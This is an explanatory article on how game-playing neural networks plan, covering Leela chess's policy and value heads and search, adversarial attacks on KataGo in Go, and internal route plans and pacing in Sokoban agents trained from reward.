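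Measured against these targets, the last layer makes the forgotten puzzles worse and the solved ones better:

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average target share of the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability after layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability in the final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Cross-entropy after layer 13 | 1.72 nats | 1.03 nats |
| Cross-entropy in the final output | 2.22 nats | 0.52 nats |

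The training objective would therefore have penalised the last layer's change in most forgotten puzzles if those positions had appeared in training, but they almost certainly did not. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network learned a preference that works well in its training games and applied it to positions where it fails. A similar coverage problem arises when a teacher avoids certain states, except that here the student has become too cautious.

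The network's own value head would also have favoured the right move over the policy head's choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, if it had evaluated the positions after both moves. Its average estimate of the chance of winning after the right move is 75.6%.

At the puzzle position itself, the same value head puts the chance of winning at only 21.6%. The researchers explain the difference with the Bellman equation, which says that a position is worth the average of the positions that follow it, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each one:

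V(s) = Σ_m π(m | s) × V(s_m)

Using the policy head's final probabilities as the weights gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value head thus estimates roughly what would happen if the policy chose the move. Before the move, it misses the same wins as the policy, so a low estimate doesn't indicate that the policy is about to miss one.

### How search restores the move

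A tree search can recover a correct move that the network rejects because it runs the network again on the position after that move, where the value head usually gives a high estimate. The policy head's low probability for the move means the search takes longer to find it, but rarely misses it altogether.

Sandmann and colleagues measured the delay by running the complete engine with different search budgets. They compared the normal network with a version whose policy head read from layer 13, while its value head still used all the layers. The table shows how often each engine played the right first move:

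| Puzzles | Policy read after | 1 position | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

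With a budget of one position, the engine plays the policy's top move. With eight, the normal network recovers more than half of the forgotten puzzles, and with 128 it recovers 92%. With 2,048, almost 1% remain unsolved. The recomputed training search failed on a few puzzles, usually because the value head rated the position after the right move as lost.

The last layer helps greatly overall but hurts in a minority of unusual positions. The table can't be used to measure this net effect, because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the final output was right. The 0% and 100% in the first column are therefore true by definition, and the comparison favours layer 13 on one set and the final layer on the other. The tournament had no such selection, and in it the full network rated almost 600 points above layer 13, a gap at which the stronger side's expected score is about 97%.

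In normal use, the search prevents most of the harm that would come from the network rejecting a correct move. Sandmann and colleagues point out that when the network runs without a search, nothing corrects the rejection, so the network chooses the wrong move.

### Why caution is not a check

A safety check would have to examine where a move leads. In the mating puzzle, the value head gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen capture and 0.3% after the retreat to c8. A check that compared these two positions would accept the capture and reject the retreat, but the network rejects the capture and accepts the retreat.

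Across the forgotten puzzles too, though less dramatically, avoiding a sacrifice often does nothing to prevent a loss. On average, the final policy gives 17% of its probability to the right move, 28% to moves that keep the game roughly level, and 27% to moves that leave the player more than two pawns behind, according to Stockfish.

Sometimes the caution limits the damage. In another forgotten puzzle, a rook sacrifice wins, but its probability falls from 88% after layer 10 to 12% in the final output. The network instead favors a rook check, after which Stockfish rates the position as almost exactly equal. That choice gives up a win without risking much, as a general preference for safe moves should often do. But the network would have to examine the position to distinguish it from one where only the sacrifice avoids defeat.

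The experiments don't rule out that the late layers apply a shallow check instead of a prior against sacrifices. These layers might follow the line only far enough to detect that the opponent can take the sacrificed piece, and miss the mate that follows. Steering can't easily separate the two explanations, because it could weaken either a general bias against sacrifices or the network's response to a specific recapture. The knight puzzle, where the last layer strengthens a sacrifice, at least shows that the late layers don't treat all sacrifices alike.

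A better test would compare pairs of positions in which the same sacrifice is available but works in only one. The late layers should lower the move's log odds by about the same amount in both positions if they apply a general prior, and by more where the sacrifice fails if they check the line. The altered boards from the patching experiments could supply such pairs.

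## What the network gets wrong without search

If the search corrects an error, the network has not fully learned to do what the search does. The forgotten puzzles contain many such errors, but they can't be used to estimate how often the network fails, because Sandmann and colleagues chose puzzles that it fails on. Computers have solved endgames with three or four pieces, so every error the network makes in them can be counted.

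### Mistakes against perfect play

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela with endgame tablebases, which list the result of every move under perfect play. In nine endgames, they tested every won or drawn position where the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million in total. They counted a move as a mistake if it threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

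The table shows the results for the best network in Leela's T60 series as of May 2021, first with the policy head alone and then with a search of 400 simulations:

| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes, policy alone | Error rate, policy alone | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen or rook against nothing | 45,435 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 | 0.06% | 0 |
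| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 0.14% | 13 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 0.15% | 36 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 0.24% | 196 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 0.25% | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 0.44% | 423 |

Overall, the strong network made a mistake in 0.23% of positions without search, and search cut the number of mistakes by 98.5%. Haque and colleagues also tested a weak network from early in training, which made mistakes in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with it. The strong network without search therefore made less than a third as many mistakes as the weak network with search.

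In a drawn position the only possible mistake is a losing move, so the error rate there measures how well a player rules out losing moves. In many of the endgames, Leela was more accurate in drawn positions than in won ones. The main exception was queen against rook, where the policy made mistakes in about 2% of the drawn positions but in fewer than 0.2% of the won ones. So in these endgames the network has no general tendency to find wins but overlook dangers.

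Haque and colleagues sorted positions by decision depth, which is the number of moves to mate in a won position and the length of the longest mate that a losing move would allow in a drawn one. In queen against rook, the search made mistakes only at high depths, but the policy also made them at low depths. The policy's error rate tended to be higher at depths with few positions. This suggests that the network relies on learned knowledge and has gaps where examples are scarce, since a network that calculated should have handled the short lines. But Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, and those counts may not match how often the positions came up in Leela's training games.

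The remaining mistakes show how much the search depends on the value head. In one position, the policy gives a slightly higher probability to a queen move that draws than to one that wins. The value head rates the winning move much higher (0.35 against 0.01), and the search corrects the choice after a few simulations. In another, the value head gives 0.91 to a king move that only draws and 0.85 to one that wins, and the search needs about 12,000 simulations to find the win. In a third, the policy gives the winning pawn move the higher probability, but a misleading value estimate makes the search choose a drawing king move until it has run about 2,700 simulations.

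### Playing strength without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured what search adds in whole games by entering three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament. The first version played the policy head's top move. The second tried every legal move and chose the one whose resulting position the value head rated best. The third ran a search of 400 simulations.

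| Version | AlphaZero: Elo | AlphaZero: puzzles solved | Leela: Elo | Leela: puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy head | 1777 | 56.1% | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Value head, every legal move | 1992 | 82.0% | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Search | 2470 | 95.6% | 2858 | 99.6% |

Leela is 566 Elo points stronger with search than with its policy alone, which gives it an expected score of about 96% against the policy. Ruoss and colleagues' network has the same name and dimensions as the one in the look-ahead experiments, although they describe theirs as convolutional.

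The value-head version looks only one move ahead, yet for both programs it removes about two thirds of the puzzle failures that the full search removes. The same network can therefore detect much of what its policy misses once it is given the position after the move. The same was true of the forgotten puzzles. Removing the other third requires searching further ahead, including examining the opponent's replies.

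The gap persists in newer networks. *Chessformer* rates its strongest Leela network at 2374 with the policy head and 2466 with the value head. The policy head solves 93.5% of puzzles, and the value head solves 97.2%. In Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), the value head typically performed about 150 Elo points better than the policy head on hard puzzles.

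Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after every legal move, using 15.3 billion estimates. Unlike visit shares, these estimates show how bad each rejected move is. The student was still much weaker than Stockfish, with a rating of 2299 against 2711, and it solved 95.4% of puzzles against 99.8%. A smaller student that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for one that learned all the estimates, but most of that difference seems to come from the second student's larger number of training examples.

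Ratings depend heavily on the opponents. The 270-million-parameter student reached 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: programs don't resign lost positions, the two groups of players rarely meet, and programs may punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The last reason, based on a chess master's informal review of the student's games, would suggest that the student doesn't fully check its opponent's replies. Because ratings depend on the opponents, the rating of 3444 that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives for the full Leela engine can't be compared with any of the ratings above.

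Simple memorisation can't explain the high ratings, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the student's training data, but either look-ahead or good pattern recognition could. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, then fell slightly with thirty-two. More layers would help with look-ahead, because each step builds on the last, but they would also help the network recognise complicated patterns.

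A network can also be right where search fails. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break. The paper's network gives the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and correctly rates a draw as the most likely result. Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for the other side after examining 11 billion positions, and continued to do so for more than 100 moves. The network probably recognised the fortress rather than looking further ahead than Stockfish.

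### The case against learned search

In September 2024, the pseudonymous LessWrong forum user p.b. published *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. It is a response to the look-ahead experiments of Jenner and colleagues, which p.b. had already disputed in the comments on Jenner's post.

Search, as p.b. uses the word, means deliberately going through possible outcomes. A network that searched would play out moves internally and evaluate the resulting positions, using a procedure general enough to work on new combinations. The alternative is multi-move pattern recognition, which p.b. had offered to explain the importance of h4 in the knight puzzle.

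In p.b.'s knight puzzle, a safety check would have to detect whether Black has a bishop on d2, because that bishop could drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, making the sacrifice fail. A network that relies on patterns has to learn this exception from examples, so if no training game contained such a defence, it would still recommend the losing sacrifice. A network that looked ahead could find the bishop's reply by combining what it has learned about how bishops move and how checks are blocked.

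The new test in the post uses the value head, which should predict a win if the network chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate. To make familiar patterns less useful, p.b. took composed chess problems from the website of a German problemists' association. Of 193,704 problems, 54,424 used normal rules and had a solution that Stockfish confirmed, and 1,895 of those had only one winning move.

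Leela's network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895. The other results did not look like calculation:

- The network solved long mates more often than short ones. A player who calculated would find the long ones harder.
- In the mates it solved, it put the chance of winning at about 40%, however long the mate was. In those it failed, the figure was about 30%.
- When the winning side was far behind in material, the predicted chance of winning fell to nearly zero, even in problems that the network solved.

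From this, p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's skill, but accepted that a mix of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would also fit the results.

Jenner, commenting on the post, suggested that the problems were so hard that the network often found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural. This is why Jenner and colleagues had discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. In response, p.b. said that using the same filter here would have invited the complaint that the puzzles were chosen to make networks fail. Jenner agreed that look-ahead may explain only a small part of Leela's strength, but did not think the results ruled out a larger contribution.

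Later work by Sandmann and colleagues weakens the value-head test. They found look-ahead in most of the forgotten puzzles they tested, even though the value head's estimates were low on average. Those estimates reflect how likely the policy is to choose the winning move, and a move can be the policy's first choice with a probability well below 50%. A prediction of 40% in a solved puzzle is therefore compatible with look-ahead, though it shows that the network does not evaluate the position as a certain win.

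The result for long mates has another explanation. According to p.b., composers of short problems probably choose more surprising first moves, since they have fewer later moves in which to be clever. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the line's length.

Much of the dispute comes from different definitions. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead, while p.b. denies something closer to search and accepts that the network must process information about later moves. Jenner even guessed that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns.

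The main disagreement is over how far the mechanism generalises. In the comments on Jenner's post, p.b. proposed testing this by training a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, with one tactical pattern removed from the mate examples only. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict those mates, because it has learned to choose the moves that lead to them. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the pattern was very narrow, but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. A similar experiment could remove one type of refutation and test whether the network still rejects moves refuted that way.

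### Higher skill and deeper layers

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, published in September 2026, examines where Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players, does the additional computation when it imitates a stronger player. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert.

The study removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in the logit of a chosen move. It then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to heads with larger effects:

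average depth = Σ (layer × size of effect) / Σ (size of effect)

In an eight-layer network, the average depth for forks of the king and queen (a single move that attacks both) rose with every increase in rating. It rose by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. A head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in later layers contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest.

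This does not necessarily mean that the expert settings look further ahead, although the study notes that human players plan more deeply as they improve. A network can use more layers without planning more moves ahead. If the extra layers mainly served look-ahead, longer lines should shift further. The study measured how much further a puzzle's solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. The difference was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, which often make sense only because of later moves, it was indistinguishable from zero. For knight forks it was 0.51, even though the fork is visible as soon as the knight lands.

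Even quiet moves and blunders shifted deeper into the network, although the blunders became less likely as the rating rose. One of the two late heads attends from valuable pieces to squares where a knight could fork them. These results favour richer pattern recognition over longer look-ahead, at least in Maia-3. They are weaker evidence about Leela, because Maia-3 learned from human games rather than from search.

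### When search doesn't catch the mistake

The search is also an imperfect check. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where researchers have trained opponents to exploit the programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, whose training resembles AlphaZero's. The adversary learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network while choosing its moves.

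The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It then passed too, which ends a game of Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. This rule is an explicit veto because it applies however highly the network rates the pass.

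Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Human amateurs can beat this adversary, but KataGo usually can't, even with the passing rule switched off and an enormous search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
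| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players.

Search helps so little because it relies on the network's evaluations. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The search examines the adversary's replies, but it uses the same value head to evaluate the position at the end of each line. Unless a line reaches the capture or comes close to it, that estimate stays high. A student trained on this search would learn from targets that contain the same error.

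KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the ring to win 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits of search.

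Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later KataGo networks, along with two others. One alternated nine rounds of training between attacker and defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. New or retrained adversaries beat all three, again by capturing rings:

| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
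|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. In both cases the extra search was an effective check, which it had not been for the original network.

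In another attack on the December 2023 network, which did not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones in an exchange where it needs to recapture one, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The adversary won 91% of games this way against KataGo at 512 visits. KataGo entered the exchange even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids and its search applies the rule exactly.

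Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness to rings. They consider self-play a likely cause, because training only against an opponent with the same blind spots gives a program little incentive to explore the positions that would expose them.

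## Plans inside Sokoban agents that had no teacher

The experiments on Leela can't show whether its look-ahead came from imitating a search. The Sokoban agents learned from reward alone and still formed internal plans, so planning can emerge without a teacher.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Stepping into a square that holds a box pushes the box one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. Other fatal pushes are harder to recognise, such as one that permanently blocks a corridor the player will need 30 steps later. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so a fast method that solves every level is unlikely to exist.

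In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained Sokoban agents with 10 points for finishing a level, 1 point for each box on a target, and a penalty of 0.01 points per step. Taufeeque and colleagues later used the same rewards but a step penalty of 0.1, while Bush and colleagues used the smaller penalty. All three teams discounted later rewards by 3% per step, so finishing a level 30 steps from now is worth 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4 points. An easy push that earns 1 point now but makes the level unsolvable therefore loses more than it gains, and the agent has to learn this from not receiving the later rewards.

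The agents' network is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from one step of the game to the next. The memory is laid out like the board: each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers at that square and its neighbours. A DRC(D,N) has D layers and runs them N times before each action. For the most studied version, DRC(3,3), one step of the game looks like this:

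s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here i_t is an encoding of the current board, s_{t−1} is the memory from the previous step, and f is one pass through the three layers, called a tick. The network runs three ticks, or nine layers of computation, before each action, and because the memory persists, it can continue unfinished work at the next step. A side channel sends a summary of the whole board to every square. After the last tick, the output layers turn the memory into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The design contains no search tree, no simulator and no list of candidate moves. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a version with 1.29 million parameters, about 1% as many as Leela's network.

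### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. They judged agents by their behaviour and looked for three signs of planning: success in new situations, learning from little data, and better results with more time to compute.

DRC(3,3) showed all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an agent that simulated futures with a learned model of the game solved 84%. When DRC(3,3) trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For the smaller DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points. An agent trained on levels with four boxes lost only 3.5 points on levels with seven.

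The researchers tested whether extra thinking time helps by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the DRC's success rate by about 5% on a set of medium-difficulty levels. A recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board showed no such gain.

The choice of medium levels may favour this result. Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times in a row with its memory wiped after every step. Such levels probably reward computation that continues across steps, so extra time may help less elsewhere. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a partly trained DRC(3,3) also failed ten times.

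An explicit search still solved more of the hard levels. The best network alone, a DRC(9,1), solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took 10 hours.

These results don't show how the network chooses its moves. As Bush and colleagues point out, complicated rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour, and a rule that takes several passes to compute would also benefit from extra time. Guez and colleagues also trained some of the same networks to imitate an expert, which is closer to distillation, but they measured only how well these students predicted the expert's moves. The studies that examined the networks' internal workings used agents trained on reward.

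### Routes drawn on the board

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) that solved 97.3% of new levels, then probed its memory for two facts about each square. The first was whether the agent would step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it would next arrive. The second, described earlier, was whether and in which direction it would next push a box off the square. Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after each game had ended.

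The table compares these probes with the controls that read the raw board. It shows F1 scores for the network's second layer, averaged over the four directions:

| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Network's memory, one square | 82 | 92 |
| Network's memory, 3 × 3 squares | 86 | 93 |
| Raw board, one square | 6 | 8 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 35 | 41 |

The single-square comparison favors the network's memory, because one square of the raw board contains almost no information about the future. The 3 × 3 comparison is fairer, and the memory is still far more informative than the board. Adding the surrounding squares barely helps the probes that read the memory, so the network evidently stores its plans for a square at that square.

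The predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Where routes cross, the predictions don't always show which one the agent will follow first. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of actions, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for such a list had 64 times as many weights but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

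If the network plans by refining these routes, they should become more accurate when it has more time. In each of 1,000 games, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read its plans after each tick. The plans in all three layers matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went by.

In one set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. Without thinking time, the agent solved at least half of these levels only when the corridor was two squares long. It needed more thinking time for longer corridors, up to three idle steps for a corridor of 14 squares.

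In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent's planned path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the corridor's mouth, the agent drops the rewarding push and plans to move the box aside. This works like a safety check, since the agent rejects an attractive move that conflicts with later steps in its plan. But the check takes time, and it can't prevent the fatal push if the agent acts before the path reaches the mouth.

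Other examples suggest that the network detects when a route fails. In five levels, the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the game had begun, and the agent found another way each time. In five more, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three and kept the longer route in two, perhaps because it treats some routes as finished. Five hand-made levels of each kind are too few to show how reliably the agent changes its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which their agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out.

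### Making the agent take the long way

To find out whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent took the shorter option. A probe has 32 weights for each possible answer, and these weights can also serve as a direction in the network's memory. The researchers added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the desired movement to the start of the long one.

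They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

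Random edits changed the agent's path about 30% of the time, but their success varied widely between random directions. Disturbing the memory along the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The edits to box routes in the third layer are the most convincing, because random edits there almost never worked.

When the researchers left out the "never" edits and marked only the start of the long route, the success rate fell in both kinds of level, but it fell much more for the agent's path than for box routes. They infer that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares it has marked as unwanted, and plans box routes more by extending them from squares already marked.

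All these edits made the agent's play worse, so the researchers also tested whether edits could improve it. They built 200 more corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking time. In one experiment, they edited only the corridor's mouth, adding the direction that represents the agent's plan to step there. The agent often then moved the box out of the way and solved the level.

Bush and colleagues inserted into the Sokoban network the reason that an attractive push would fail, and the network rejected the push. This is a more direct test than any in the Leela studies. The edit worked very well in the second layer but less well in the third, where editing the box's route was more effective. They suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in the second layer or on the way to the third.

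### Fifty steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and tested similar probes on the hard levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. They left out the first five steps of each game, when the plan is still forming.

They also used a more precise edit. Bush and colleagues added the same amount to the memory whatever it already contained. The newer method makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level α:

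h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of activations at one square, and p is the probe's list of weights for that direction. If the score p·h has already reached α, the formula changes nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

The success rate of about 49% given earlier for box edits comes from this method, and is well below the 80.6% in the hand-made levels. The new test was harder because it used ordinary states from difficult levels, where another direction may well ruin the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent often did not follow an edit that would have led to an obvious deadlock, so they also counted how often at least one of the three other directions worked. By that measure, the success rate was 82.5%.

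This second figure only weakly supports their explanation. If each edit succeeded independently 49% of the time, at least one of three would succeed 87% of the time, even if deadlocks played no part. The agent's refusals are better evidence, and suggest the network can override a plan that researchers have written into its memory. It also abandons bad plans once the editing stops. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed an imposed route for four steps, then switched to a shorter one as soon as the researchers stopped intervening.

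Most of the planning takes place in the recurrent layers. The original output layers accept only boards of 10 × 10 squares, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with simple probes for the next action. Without retraining, the network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, including one of 13 × 17 squares. It solved every level in a series of zigzag corridors up to 15 × 15 but none of the larger ones, no matter how much computing time it had, so something other than time also limits its plans.

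The two teams trained their agents separately and reached similar conclusions about plans, though the teams share one author. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, later gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' findings. Over three runs, the AI teams recovered an average of 75.8% of the original paper's 11 main findings. They did best at finding information with probes and worse at explaining or changing the plans. They missed the finding that routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

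The experiment tests AI scientists, and its main results add nothing new about the Sokoban agent. It is also an imperfect replication, because the training data for models released in 2026 may have included the 2025 paper. But memorization alone probably doesn't explain the result, since other research systems built on some of the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings.

### Thinking time and pacing

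In the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, planning appeared early in training. They saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, and trained new probes for each copy. The plans became easier to read over the same period in which the agent began to solve more medium levels when it was given extra time to compute. This timing is consistent with the agent using its plans, but many abilities improve early in training, so the timing is weaker evidence than the edits.

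Taufeeque and colleagues followed their agent over two billion training steps. Most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million. It then levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the agent had learned when to give itself time on medium levels, so the forced pauses helped less.

Six idle steps at the start raised the fully trained agent's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. Pauses of more than 16 steps helped slightly less. On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. The extra time also made its plans longer and more accurate. Most likely, the agent had been committing to easy pushes before its plan was complete.

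Outside these experiments, the agent often creates its own idle steps by walking in a small circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels. A cycle does not advance the puzzle, and the agent loses 0.1 points per step, so training should have removed cycles unless they helped in some other way.

Walking in a circle could raise the agent's expected score. Suppose the agent solves a level in 40 steps. It earns 14 points and loses 4 in step penalties, for a total of 10. If it instead makes a push that leaves the level unsolvable and runs to a limit of 120 steps with two boxes on targets, it ends with 2 − 12, or −10. A four-step circle loses 0.4 points, so, ignoring discounting, it raises the expected score whenever it increases the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points.

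Several results suggest that the agent paces to gain computing time:

- Most cycles begin in the first five steps, when the plan is least complete and a mistake can cost the most.
- On the hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in other games. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points outside them.
- Six idle steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
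- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of idle steps, the agent usually carried on as before. In at least 60% of cases, it followed the same path for the next 30 steps or more.

These results would also fit a less purposeful explanation. An agent whose plan keeps changing might set off in one direction and then come back. Something like this happened in a level with two equally good routes, where the agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. Extra time would settle the plan and so prevent this backtracking too.

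The best evidence that indecision does not explain the circling comes from retraining. The original agent had no action for standing still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new ones that did. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did so, but the total number of steps spent standing still or walking in circles stayed roughly constant. An agent that circled only because it kept switching between plans would not be expected to replace circling with standing still. The researchers accept that a small share of the cycles are accidental.

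So training seems to have made the agent delay irreversible pushes until it has a better plan. The network may do this without representing it as a goal. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The agent also does not always wait long enough, since forcing it to think longer still prevents some fatal pushes.

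### Other networks and a game with opponents

The DRC's memory matches the layout of the board, which could make it unusually good at drawing routes. Both teams therefore examined other networks:

| Network | Studied by | Evidence of plans | Effect of thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues | Box probe has an F1 score of 72% and is better at near pushes than distant ones | Plans improve, and over 60% of early cycles disappear |
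| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | Probes find both kinds of route | Solves 0.8% more medium levels |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | Probes find both kinds of route, but only in later layers | Solves 5.3% more medium levels |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | Taufeeque and colleagues | Box probe has an F1 score of 84.5% and predicts 80% of pushes 50 steps ahead | None, because it has no memory |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Bush and colleagues | Probes find both kinds of route, and edits to the first layer change behaviour | None, because it has no memory |

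The ResNets are the most relevant to Leela because, like Leela's network, they have no memory and compute everything in a single pass. They still form long plans, which become more accurate from layer to layer. In the 24-block network, the plan for the boxes is clearest around layer 10 and the plan for the agent's steps around layer 16, as if the network first computes where the boxes should go and then how the agent can get behind them.

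Planning in a single pass seems to limit performance. After two billion steps of training, the 9-block ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3), even though the ResNet had more than twice as many parameters. It restarts its plan at every step, so it can't gain time by pacing. If it hasn't detected the flaw in a push by its last layer, it still has to output an action.

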